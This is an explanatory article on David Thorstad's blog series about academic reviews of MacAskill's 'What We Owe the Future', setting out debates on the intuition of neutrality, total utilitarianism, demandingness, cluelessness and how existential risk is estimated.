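# David Thorstad's blog series "Academics review What We Owe the Future"

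## What is Thorstad's series, and what does the book it discusses argue?

"Academics review What We Owe the Future" is a series of three blog posts by David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University. In each post, Thorstad draws lessons from one philosopher's review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The book defends longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Thorstad criticises the movement on his blog, though he agrees with much of its philosophy.

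### The three posts

The blog was first called Ineffective Altruism. Thorstad announced it on 20 December 2022 in *New blog* (Thorstad 2022), with four opening series, including this one. The first post in this series was already published by then. The other two had followed by 14 May 2023, when Thorstad described the contents of all three in *Blog update* (Thorstad 2023).

Part 1 covers Kieran Setiya's review and population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Part 2 covers Richard Yetter Chappell's review, the value of future people, existential risk, and the relation between longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. Part 3 covers Regina Rini's review, demandingness (how much sacrifice a moral view requires of its followers), cluelessness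 (being unable to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance), and the difficulty of assessing existential risks. In a second summary, in *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) describes the topic of the Setiya post more specifically as the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. He also notes that Chappell found many things to like in the book.

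Thorstad said he was drawing on some of his favourite academic reviews, so the series is a selection rather than a full survey. City Journal lists Julian Baggini and Kathleen Stock among the other philosophers who had written about the book. One of the three reviewers in the series largely sided with MacAskill, so it is not wholly critical.

In a comment on the launch announcement, a reader named Noah Scales objected to the blog's original name. Scales complained that the posts on climate risk mostly set one effective altruist's work against another's, and that a blog so close to the movement's own views should not have that name. Within five months, Thorstad had renamed it Reflective Altruism. He wrote that the old name had "hit much harder" than he intended and misled readers about how serious the content was. It also overlapped with some earlier online discourse that he did not want to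 be associated with.

Thorstad would have readers give these three blog posts less weight than his papers. In the comments under the launch announcement, he listed among his more controversial opinions that effective altruists rely too heavily on unpublished reports and blog posts, and he admitted the irony. Two years later he wrote that much of his academic work was of significantly higher quality than his blogging. His detailed arguments about the size of existential risk, and about AI in particular, are in those papers and in other series on the blog.

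### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill, in *What We Owe The Future*, opens the first chapter with the whole case in three short sentences, whose content he considers simple and not particularly controversial. Set out as premises, they are:

Premise 1: Future people count.

Premise 2: There could be very many of them.

Premise 3: We can make their lives go better.

MacAskill defends the first premise by appeal to ordinary morality. In Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*, a short summary in his own voice, he says that harm is harm whenever it occurs, and that we overlook future people largely because they cannot bargain with us or speak up for themselves. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that their interests always deserve the same weight as those of present people. Someone who thinks we owe more to our own children and contemporaries than to strangers in the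 year 5000 can therefore accept the premise.

The second premise rests on a comparison of timescales. Written history covers about five thousand years, and humanity might have millions of years ahead of it. MacAskill therefore argues that we live at the beginning of history, though we are used to thinking of ourselves as latecomers. The premise concerns how many future people there could be, which may be far more than we should expect. If humanity is quite likely to die out within a few centuries, the expected number of future people is much smaller than the possible number.

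The argument depends most on the third premise. MacAskill supports it partly with history, arguing that the values that come to dominate a society are contingent, so if history were run again they might turn out very differently. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks may not have been inevitable on either moral or economic grounds. If he is right, people who campaigned for abolition may have changed the course of the following centuries. But contingency implies only that different actions would have led to a different world, not that anyone at the time could have said which actions would lead to a better one. Worries about cluelessness arise from this uncertainty.

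The three premises together give us some reason to help future people. To make this a *key* priority, MacAskill also needs to claim that the help we can give is large compared with the other good we could do. He argues that it is, because we live at an unusual time, when technology and society are changing so fast that few people who ever live will have as much power over the long-term future as we do.

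He describes two ways of using that power. We can ensure that civilisation survives, by averting permanent catastrophes, or we can change its trajectory, so that it goes better for as long as it lasts. Survival mainly adds to the quantity of future life, and a better trajectory adds to its quality. Chappell (2022), in *Review of What We Owe the Future*, divides the book's case in much the same way, into reducing the risk of premature extinction and improving values and institutions before they become permanent.

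Much of the debate about the book concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Scales doubted that the distinction mattered in practice, since whatever we do to prevent the lesser disaster tends to help against the greater one too. Thorstad answered with the standard reasoning in the field: so many people might live in the future that, if they count, losing all of them would be many orders of magnitude worse than a recoverable disaster. It therefore matters which kind of disaster a given threat could cause. He added that the exact definition of existential risk was still "up for grabs".

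MacAskill's two routes overlap but are not the same. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe without human extinction, while a modest but lasting improvement in humanity's values would change its trajectory without removing any existential risk. The two routes can even conflict. *Against Maxipok*, a later essay from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, gives an example in which merging the world's governments into a single state would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian rule. "Maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability that we avoid existential catastrophe, seems to recommend the merger. The essay concludes that we should also try to influence which values and institutions become locked in.

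AI matters to both routes in the book. On survival, MacAskill counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not share human goals among the most severe extinction threats, together with engineered pathogens. On trajectory, he worries about "value lock-in", an event after which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. The economist Robin Hanson, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, took lock-in to be the book's main concern apart from the importance of the future itself.

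Human regimes lose their founding purposes because leaders die, successors reinterpret what they inherit, and rivals take over. *AGI and lock-in*, a separate analysis of how AGI could make values permanent, argues that AGI could remove these sources of drift. It would make it technically feasible to store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss, and then to build AGI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years. The values need not be good ones, which is why MacAskill cares what they are before AGI arrives.

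AI is nevertheless only one of the book's subjects, which also include climate change, nuclear war, the depletion of fossil fuels and long technological stagnation. MacAskill's advice on AI is more tentative than his advice on, for example, pandemic preparedness. Because so much is unknown, he recommends learning more and keeping options open. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), he named the safe governance of advanced AI as one of three good causes for donors, along with preventing pandemics and promoting better values. His emphasis has since shifted. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, the host said he had reoriented his work towards AGI.

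### Where Thorstad stands

Thorstad wrote the posts while he was a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for academic research on how to do good most effectively. According to his CV, he worked there from July 2020 until August 2023, when he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt. In October 2025, he told the podcast Into AI Safety that longtermism had at first been part of the job, and that he kept working on it because the idea had become influential and it was important to get it right.

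Thorstad doubts longtermism and doubts that humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk, but his position is unusual for a critic. He wrote in 2023 that he accepts or is sympathetic to consequentialism, on which the rightness of acts depends on how good their consequences are, and totalism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. He said the same of expected value maximisation, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the act with the highest total, and of fanaticism, which in philosophy means the willingness to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a large one.

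A made-up calculation helps explain why people find this combination surprising. Suppose that a trillion people will live good lives if humanity survives the century, and that a million dollars can lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is a trillion divided by a billion, or 1,000 lives. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, the figure Thorstad gives for the best current charities, the same money would save 200 people today. If all lives count the same, the long-term project does five times as much good, and a larger future would widen the gap. Thorstad's totalism counts the trillion lives as a benefit, his commitment to expected value maximisation justifies multiplying them by the change in probability, and his fanaticism rules out dismissing a one-in-a-billion chance as too small to act on. According to Thorstad, it was widely thought at Oxford in 2020 that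 this kind of combination led almost inevitably to longtermism.

The numbers remain open to dispute, and Thorstad concentrates on them. He questions whether the future is really that large in expectation and whether a million dollars really buys that much safety. He does not treat existential risk as unimportant in principle. In a reply to a reader under the 2023 *Blog update*, he wrote that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be terrifying on many moral views, including his own, and that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk would need to argue that the probability is well below 1%.

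Because Thorstad is sympathetic to totalism, some of the objections the series covers are not available to him. Totalism implies that an additional happy life makes the world better, so he cannot reject longtermism simply by adopting the intuition of neutrality. The lessons he draws from Setiya on that subject are therefore not necessarily his own reasons for doubting longtermism.

In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad distinguished a minimal version of longtermism, for which he cited MacAskill, from the much stronger view that improving the long-term future is by far the most important thing we can do now. He generally argues against the stronger view, and he conceded that the weaker the thesis becomes, the less he disagrees with it. MacAskill's official definition is on the weak side, since it makes improving the long-term future only "*a* key moral priority". Thorstad could therefore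 be right in most of what he argues without refuting the book's stated thesis, although that thesis would then give a donor little help in deciding whether to fund AI safety or bed nets.

### How the series stopped

By May 2023 Thorstad had "temporarily paused" the series. He explained that the gold standard for an academic book review is one in a leading scholarly journal, and that he would resume once journals had published some of sufficient quality. This standard was stricter than his original one, since Setiya had written for the magazine *Boston Review* and Chappell had published his review online. Journals are slow, and the philosopher Michael Plant's review, which found the case for longtermism unpersuasive, did not come out in *Utilitas* until December 2023, sixteen months after the book.

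Thorstad did not resume the series. In December 2024 he listed it as on an extended pause and expected it to stay paused, because several years had passed since the book came out and he had "not been overly impressed" with many of the recent reviews, which he did not name.

By then Thorstad was writing his own book, *Beyond Longtermism*. In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that critics of longtermism tend to look for a single fatal flaw, and so have to rely on a very strong claim that many readers will reject. For his book, he preferred to build a case from many modest, overlapping challenges. On his forum profile, where his comments run into 2026, he still directs readers to the blog, but he has not announced a fourth part of the series there.

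## Does adding happy people make the world better, and does longtermism depend on it?

The intuition of neutrality fits how most people think about having children. If a couple decide against having a third child who would have been happy, few of us would say they have made the world worse. But hardly anyone is neutral about creating a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering, so the intuition covers only lives that would be worth living. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, relied on the intuition in the review that Thorstad discusses in Part 1.

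### What neutrality does to the numbers

Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics* (*Boston Review*, August 2022) starts with the longtermist's arithmetic. If humanity lasts another million years, which is typical for a mammalian species, then even at a tenth of today's population there will be about 8 trillion future people, a thousand for each person now alive. Suppose you can either save a million lives today or lower the probability of premature extinction by one in a million. The second option saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should choose it and let the million die.

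Setiya finds utilitarianism radically counterintuitive, partly because the same calculation would justify killing a million people to get the same reduction in risk. But he grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and that their altruism can respect people's rights. Someone who puts family first and refuses to violate anyone's rights can still ask how to do the most good for strangers, most of whom may live in the future. So he instead questions whether extra lives add value.

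If adding happy people doesn't make the world better, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves only 8,000 lives in expectation, all from the 8 billion people alive today. Saving a million people would save more than 100 times as many. Extinction would still be horrifying on this view, because it would kill everybody, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

City Journal reports a comparison that Setiya uses to make the view attractive. He finds it natural to regard a disaster that kills 99% of humanity as almost as bad as one that kills everyone, whereas MacAskill thinks extinction would be much worse. Suppose the survivors of the first disaster rebuild, and their descendants include Setiya's 8 trillion. If we count only deaths, the losses are 7.92 billion and 8 billion lives, a difference of 1%. If we also count the people who would never be born, the loss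 from extinction is about a thousand times as large as the loss from the first disaster.

Setiya's reaction is weak evidence for neutrality, though many readers will share it. We are bad at feeling the difference between billions and trillions, so our sense that the two disasters are similarly bad may be unreliable. And some people who think extinction is far worse have reasons unrelated to the number of people, such as the end of art and science.

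Setiya is also troubled by MacAskill's tone. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Population ethics*, Setiya complains of "how little [MacAskill] is alarmed" by a study he commissioned, which found that society would probably survive a nuclear war that killed 99% of us. This seems a little unfair, because a totalist counts those 7.92 billion deaths in full and can be reassured about humanity's survival without being calm about the war. In the same passage, Setiya also disputes MacAskill's claim that crops in most regions could tolerate the heat of fifteen degrees of warming. He may well be right to distrust it, but that disagreement is about climate science and doesn't depend on population ethics.

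Setiya accepts much of MacAskill's concern with improving humanity's trajectory, but rejects the main reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad. He thinks we should care about the lives of the people who will exist, but not about how many good lives there will be. If neutrality is right, he writes, our ethical equations "are not swamped by small risks of extinction". He adds that we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics, value lock-in and nuclear war. Steele chose Setiya's conclusion to represent the case against longtermism in a handout, *Neutrality and Longtermism*.

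### Equal, or on a par?

MacAskill argues against neutrality using the case of a couple with three options. They can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines but otherwise have a good life, or wait and have a healthier child later. The later child would grow from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If the couple waits, the child who would have had migraines never exists, rather than existing without them.

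Set out as premises, the argument is:

Premise 1: Having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child.

Premise 2: Having the healthier child is exactly as good as having no child.

Conclusion: Having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthier child.

The conclusion is plainly false, since it would be better to wait. Two things that are each equal to a third must be equal to each other, so one of the premises must be false. But neutrality appears to imply both.

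Setiya replies that neutrality implies neither. On his version, staying childless and having a child who will live well enough are "on a par", which means that neither is better but they aren't equal. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang and illustrates it with careers. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet. If the two were exactly equal, adding a pound a year to the philosopher's salary would make philosophy the better choice, and it clearly doesn't. So being a badly paid philosopher and being a well-paid one can both be on a par with being a poet, although it is better to be well paid. In the same way, having either child can be on a par with having none, although it is better to have the healthier one.

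A reader commenting on Chappell's essay *Puzzles for Everyone* objected that Setiya had ignored transitivity, the principle that if A is equal to B and B is equal to C, then A is equal to C. Chappell thinks neutrality is badly mistaken, but in the same discussion he defended Setiya on this point, because Chang designed parity as a relation that is not transitive. Chappell was right, so the migraine case refutes neutrality if "neutral" means "equal", but it does not refute Setiya's version.

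Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, thinks the migraine argument is characteristically bad for a different reason. We can have duties to whoever comes to exist, even if we don't yet know who that will be. The couple might owe a good start to whichever child they have. That would explain why they should wait, with no need to compare how good the resulting worlds are. Such a duty would also leave them free to have no child at all, as neutrality requires. But it doesn't explain every case. If the couple conceived later only because a cancelled train kept them apart for a month, most of us would still think things had turned out better, even though nobody had fulfilled a duty.

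Setiya's reply has a gap of its own. Philosophy and poetry are presumably on a par because they offer different kinds of value that we can't measure on one scale. It is less obvious why a world should be hard to compare with the same world plus one more happy person, when the extra happiness is of the same kind as everyone else's. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that a mere difference in how many people exist is not enough to make two populations incommensurable (impossible to value on a single scale). He suggests that a version of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, captures the intuition better. But he finds that view problematic too, and ends up proposing a version of total utilitarianism.

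### A harm that disappears

The philosopher John Broome has an objection that applies even if we grant Setiya's claim about parity. He argues that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out real harms. MacAskill knew Broome's work, and Hyde, who reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for a philosophy journal, traces the book's last argument against neutrality to Broome's *Weighing Lives*. In the following example, any positive wellbeing number represents a life worth living.

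| Outcome | Woman who already exists | Possible child |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | never exists |
| Child at no cost | 10 | 3 |
| Child at a cost | 9 | 8 |

If adding the child is neutral, then an outcome in which the woman has the child and loses a point ought to be worse than one in which she has no child, because nothing should offset her loss. But the second and third outcomes both contain the woman and the child, and the third is better than the second because the woman has one point less and the child has five more.

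Suppose the third outcome is worse than having no child. The second outcome is worse than the third, so it must also be worse than having no child. But neutrality implies that the second outcome is on a par with having no child, because it only adds a good life and leaves nobody worse off. So the third outcome is not worse than having no child, even though the woman is worse off in it. Adding the child has offset her loss, although neutrality was supposed to mean that the addition counts for nothing.

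This complicates Setiya's use of neutrality. He wants to leave the 8 trillion possible people out of the calculation, so that the choice depends on the million we could save today. But if extra lives can cancel harms, they can't be left out. Saving a million people may then be neither better nor worse than slightly lowering the risk of extinction, which would conflict with the firm common-sense judgment that we should save the million.

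Setiya could avoid this problem by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other options are available, as some philosophers do. That would block the step from the second outcome to the third. He could also give up ranking outcomes here and say that our duties are to people, along the lines Wolfendale suggests. That would fit his remark, quoted in City Journal, that morality is "made for us" and rests on our common humanity. But his argument would then no longer be about whether extra lives make the world better, and he would need to explain what we owe to people whose existence depends on what we do.

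### Does longtermism need total utilitarianism?

Richard Yetter Chappell's review, the subject of Part 2, takes the other side. Thorstad is sympathetic to totalism, so he is closer to Chappell than to Setiya on the value of extra lives. Chappell finds the case for longtermism compelling. He wants us to keep expanding the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests we take seriously, to include future generations. He names nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI as existential risks. He admits it is hard to know what to do in practice, but argues that even small actions can be valuable when so much is uncertain.

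Chappell describes the longtermism in MacAskill's book as much weaker than total utilitarianism, though readers often confuse the two. Total utilitarianism combines totalism with the claim that we must always produce the largest sum of wellbeing, and MacAskill's longtermism doesn't fully require either. You can think that an extra happy life makes the world somewhat better while also thinking that your own children come first and that you may not kill one person to save two. Chappell also accuses Setiya of offering a false choice between totalism and neutrality.

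Chappell allows for two kinds of reason. Suppose we can either benefit Ann, who already exists, or create Ben, who would be as happy as Ann would be with the benefit. In his view, either act would make the world better, which gives us a reason to do it. But we also have a reason to want what is good for Ann in particular, so we have more reason to benefit her than to create Ben.

How much weight MacAskill needs to give possible people depends on the numbers. In Setiya's example, lowering the risk of extinction protects 8,000 existing people in expectation and makes possible 8 million future ones. For this to beat saving a million people today, each future life must have at least about an eighth of the weight of a present one. At a tenth, we should save the million. The threshold would be lower if the future held more people. Someone who rejects totalism can therefore still reach MacAskill's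 conclusion about extinction, but only if they give possible people substantial weight or expect a very long future.

Work on the quality of the future depends much less on whether adding happy people makes the world better. If a permanent tyranny would make trillions of people miserable, neutrality about creating happy people gives us no reason to ignore them. But the migraine case matters here, because almost anything we do on a large scale changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a policy that improves life in 2300 will mostly benefit people who would not otherwise have existed. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for some particular person, it is hard to condemn even the tyranny, as long as its subjects' lives are worth living. Setiya's version of neutrality avoids this problem, because he can still say that it is better to have the healthier child or the freer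 population.

### The price of neutrality

Chappell replies to Setiya in *Puzzles for Everyone*. His main complaint is that Setiya doesn't mention the problems with neutrality when he dismisses the total view because of one implication, the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Ten billion people with wellbeing of 100 have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people with wellbeing of 1 have a total of two trillion. On the total view, the enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is therefore better than the smaller one living in utopia.

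Chappell thinks neutrality is worse. It implies that a future utopia is no better, in prospect, than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for people alive now could more than make up for humanity going extinct after them. Readers might be tempted by the party because they would benefit from it, so he asks them to imagine Cleopatra making the decision two thousand years ago.

Neutrality also gives the wrong answer about the repugnant conclusion. We would like to say that utopia is better than the vast, drab population, but neutrality implies only that they are on a par. Chappell proposes that a satisfactory theory should rank utopia above both the drab population and the barren rock. The total view ranks it above only the barren rock, and neutrality ranks it above neither. He has more hope for theories on which the value of an extra life varies with the size of the population, or which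 give special weight to the most excellent lives, though he admits that every option has severe drawbacks.

A critic in the comments pointed out that, on many neutral views, creating people is good if existing people want it, and most of us do. We plant trees, do science and build institutions partly because we expect people to be around after us. So neutrality would clearly favour ending humanity only in a strange world where nobody minded. Chappell replied that a sufficiently good party might change what people wanted.

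The same critic thought the Cleopatra case begged the question, since we can't help picturing ourselves as deprived of lives we already have. Chappell replied that he was appealing instead to the fact that we are glad to have come into existence. But Setiya can accept that gladness. He says we should welcome someone's existence as a good thing once they are born, but denies that we should have seen it as an improvement beforehand. City Journal's reviewer asked how adding something good, without anything bad, could fail to be an improvement. That is a fair question, and the barren rock case raises it more clearly than the Cleopatra case, because it doesn't involve anyone's gratitude.

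Chappell also raises the same puzzle about a single life. If we simply add up the moments, an immensely long life of drab moments, each barely worth having, is better for you than a century in utopia, which seems wrong. Being neutral about extra time can't help, because it would mean that an early death did you no harm. Chappell argues that we need some other way to balance quality against quantity within a life, and that once we have one, we may as well use it for populations.

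A defender of neutrality can resist the parallel because extra years go to a person who already exists and would lose by dying, whereas someone who is never created loses nothing. Chappell's argument still removes one common motive for neutrality, the wish to escape the repugnant conclusion, because the same problem arises for extra years of life, where neutrality doesn't help. Another motive is the worry that, if extra lives count, enough of them could outweigh severe harm to people who already exist. Chappell would rather address that worry by allowing us to give priority to ourselves and those close to us. He compares this to organ donation, where you may keep your kidneys even though the patients who need them have value.

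### A short chapter for a large claim

Setiya and Chappell agree that a great deal depends on population ethics. Michael Plant, the founder of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, reviewed the book in *Utilitas* after Thorstad had paused the series. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* (2023), he objects that outside the first chapter the book discusses ethics only in chapters 8 and 9, which he finds too brief even for an author with so much ground to cover. He notes that MacAskill ends up with the total view or, more exactly, a version with a low but positive "critical level", on which an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above that level. If the critical level were 2, a life at 3 would add 1. Since most of the lives longtermists hope for would be far above any low critical level, the change makes little difference to the value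 of preventing extinction.

Although a brief argument can be right and MacAskill was writing for the general public, Plant's complaint damages the book's claim that its premises are simple and not particularly controversial. Jan Narveson, Melinda Roberts and Johann Frick, among others, have written sympathetically about views on which we have no such reason to create happy people. A reader who accepts such a view can agree that future people count, in the sense that we should not harm them, without agreeing that there should be more of them. Setiya likewise says that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on contentious claims in population ethics.

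Plant had other objections, including that the book leaves it unclear how seriously we should take longtermism and how much of our resources it should get. A longtermist who blogs about economics and ethics replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Plant's reasons were not very convincing and that he was happy to remain a longtermist. He said he was defending longtermism more than *What We Owe the Future*. Both could be right, since there might be a better case for longtermism than the one MacAskill had space to make.

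## Can we know how to help the far future, and how much must we give up for it?

In his summary of Part 3, Thorstad names the three themes he took from Regina Rini's review but doesn't explain how Rini argued for them. Other philosophers have developed each worry in detail, including Andreas Mogensen on demandingness, Hilary Greaves on cluelessness and Thorstad on inscrutability. None of these worries depends on the intuition of neutrality, so they matter even to someone who agrees with Chappell that extra happy lives make the world better.

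### The size of the sacrifice

Critics have long complained that utilitarianism asks too much of us. Their usual example is a rich person who must keep giving to the poor until she has little left. Concern for the far future leads to a similar argument:

Premise 1: We must always do whatever produces the most good in expectation.

Premise 2: Future people could vastly outnumber us, so our resources can do far more good for them than for us.

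Conclusion: We must give up almost everything we have for the sake of future people.

Most of us would reject the conclusion, but Mogensen (2019) argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that the usual ways of softening utilitarianism don't avoid it.

He starts with a model that economists use to work out how much a generation should save. Every generation is the same size, and everyone in it is equally rich. People invest whatever they don't consume, at a rate of return r. In each period there is a small probability δ that humanity goes extinct. Finally, η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The best share of output to save is then roughly

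(r − δ) / (ηr)

Suppose r is 4%, δ is 0.1% and η is 1. An η of 1 means that a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. Each generation should then save about 97% of what it produces.

The economist Partha Dasgupta suggests setting η between 2 and 4, which would lower the figure to between 49% and 24%. But raising η also greatly increases what the rich owe the poor today. If one person consumes 10 times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 10 times as much to the poorer person when η is 1, 100 times as much when η is 2, and 10,000 times as much when η is 4.

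We could instead give future wellbeing less weight simply because it is in the future, but many philosophers find that indefensible. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) considers a more respectable version, in which each generation may favour the generations closest to it. He thinks this works best for decisions that concern the whole global community, such as climate policy.

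Samuel Scheffler, a moral philosopher, would let people multiply the importance of their own interests by some fixed number. This doesn't protect them from extreme demands when so many people could live in the future. If a billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. You would have to value your own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's to be excused from dying to achieve this.

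Asking only for each person's fair share doesn't help either. If every rich person gave to relieve poverty, each would need to give fairly little. But the 97% figure already assumes that every later generation will save as much as it should. If our grandchildren were going to spend everything, we would have less reason to save for them, so the burden is heaviest when everyone does their part.

Even if we are neutral about creating happy people, we would still have to give up a lot for the far future, as long as we count miserable lives as bad. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children after great suffering, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10^16 people would include about 31 billion children with the disease.

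Derek Parfit suggested the best reply, which is to reject Premise 1 and limit the sacrifice itself. If nobody has to give away more than, say, a tenth of their income, the limit stays the same however many people will live in the future. This reply works where Scheffler's multiplier fails, though we would still need a reason to set the limit at a tenth and not a fifth.

Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of helping people who are badly off today. Even if we were required to give only a limited amount, for example a tenth of our income, we would still have to choose between these causes. Demandingness is therefore a much bigger problem for utilitarianism than for longtermism, and MacAskill can accept such a limit without changing the thesis of his book.

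MacAskill has been less cautious elsewhere. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that many everyday acts have major unforeseeable consequences. They argue that, if we accept the usual moral constraints on doing harm, we should try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. They find it most promising to respond by accepting, in practice, a highly demanding duty to benefit others in the long term.

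### Flies and bed nets

Ahmed (2022), a philosopher writing in UnHerd, gives an example of an unforeseeable consequence. If you don't stop at a traffic light, you might miss a fly that you would otherwise have hit. The fly has several million descendants, and a mutation in one of them brings a pandemic to Europe.

This is no reason to stop at the light, because stopping could just as easily lead to disaster by saving a fly. If each choice has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a million deaths, each causes a millionth of a death in expectation, and the two cancel out. That leaves the ordinary reason to stop, which is that you might hit somebody. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it is relatively harmless.

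She is more worried about "complex" cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect good long-run effects and other reasons to expect bad ones, but no way to weigh them. A programme that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria is a plausible example, because it also affects population size, economic growth and how much healthcare the government provides. A larger population might bring new ideas and more trade, or it might strain public services. Unlike the two stories about the fly, these possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

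The argument from cluelessness is then:

Premise 1: Whether a policy is good overall depends on all its expected effects, including the distant ones.

Premise 2: The distant effects are often large enough to outweigh the immediate ones.

Premise 3: We often have conflicting reasons about whether the distant effects are good or bad, and no way to weigh them.

Conclusion: We often can't tell whether a policy is good overall.

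The million dollars would save 200 people today. Suppose that reasonable estimates of its long-run effect range from 500 lives lost to 800 saved. The total is then somewhere between 300 lost and 1,000 saved, so we can't say whether the programme does good overall. We could take the midpoint, but we have no particular reason to think it is right.

If this argument works, it is a problem for everyone, including longtermists, who can't consistently use it to dismiss bed nets and then fund a project whose distant effects are just as obscure.

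### Do the distant effects matter that much?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad says he thinks our best option is rarely one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of anything else we could do. One reason is what he calls rapid diminution, where very large effects may be so improbable that they add little to the expected value.

The expected long-run value of an act depends on how fast the probability of an effect falls as its size grows. Suppose an act has a 1% chance of saving 100 lives in the long run, which is worth one life in expectation. If each tenfold increase in the number of lives saved is a hundred times less likely, the chance of saving 1,000 lives adds a tenth of a life and the chance of saving 10,000 adds a hundredth. But if each tenfold increase is only five times less likely, those chances add two lives and four lives, and the total keeps growing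 as larger effects are counted.

Thorstad's evidence that they fall fast comes from economists who look for lasting effects of historical events. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the worst-hit areas and other areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

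This is good evidence that local damage can heal, but weaker evidence about the changes longtermists care about most, because comparing more and less heavily bombed districts can't detect an effect on the whole country or world. Thorstad accepts that the atomic bombings had other long-term effects, since they ended a major war. He also mentions studies that find lasting effects, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa worst hit by the slave trade, though he says many such findings are disputed.

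Distant effects may also wash out, meaning that possible benefits and harms largely cancel in expectation. For example, you might crash into the future founder of a world government while driving down the road, or into her chief opponent. The Roman sack of Carthage changed history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Researchers have tested some forecasts over 20 or 30 years, with mixed results. Thorstad knows of no studies of forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow areas of science.

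He uses a formula to show what unreliable forecasts should do to our estimates. If we start out thinking that good and bad effects are equally likely, we should multiply any forecast by

1 / (1 + N/V)

where V is the variance of the effects we thought possible beforehand and N is the variance of the forecast's error. If N is 99 times V, a forecast that a policy will save 1,000 lives should raise our estimate from zero to only ten.

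This works better for the fly than for the bed nets. The formula requires us to start with a single set of probabilities centred on zero, and anyone with complex cluelessness will deny having one. Thorstad acknowledges that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in such cases. Rapid diminution helps more with the bed nets. If their expected long-run effect is somewhere between 20 lives lost and 30 saved, the 200 lives saved now make the total expected effect positive, even though we can't narrow the range.

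Finally, Thorstad argues that we can choose only among options we have thought of. Preventing blindness in seventeen particular children on particular days might transform the world's future, for example, but nobody could identify those children, so a donor can't act on the possibility.

### The asteroid exception

Longtermists can reply that some interventions have lasting and foreseeable effects. Thorstad agrees, and gives the example of the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded to track dangerous asteroids. For about $70 million, it has mapped roughly 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Avoiding extinction can matter for a very long time. Astronomers can predict orbits much better than anyone can predict politics, and the only question about value we need to answer is whether it would be good for humanity to continue.

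Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per life on the lowest estimate he considers, 10^13 future lives, which seems too low. He says that such an asteroid hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries and assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. Multiplying these numbers gives about 1,700 lives for a century of protection, or roughly $42,000 each, which is worse than bed nets. With 10^16 future lives, the cost falls to about $42 each. The survey can still be an excellent purchase, but only if the future is large and we could act usefully on the warning.

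Asteroid tracking shows that we are not always clueless about how to help the far future, but we can't infer from it that other longtermist projects are similar. Thorstad argues that work on engineered pandemics and AI has much less evidence behind it.

### Risks that are hard to study

Thorstad uses "regression to the inscrutable" for a shift in which effective altruists place "increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". His argument can be set out as follows:

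The first premise is that when researchers have looked closely at the risks they can study well, such as asteroids and climate change, they have usually found extinction very unlikely.

Premise 2: People who still think the total risk is high have moved their concern to risks that are harder to study.

Premise 3: The fact that a risk is hard to study is not evidence that it is large.

Conclusion: We should lower our estimate of the total risk, not move it elsewhere.

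In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast Bio(un)ethical, Pierson and Gibert suggested that the pattern might be reasonable, because if we have ruled out the risks we can measure, any remaining concern should be about the risks we can't. Thorstad agreed that if existential risk is high, it must come from sources that are hard to evaluate, but he doesn't accept that it is high.

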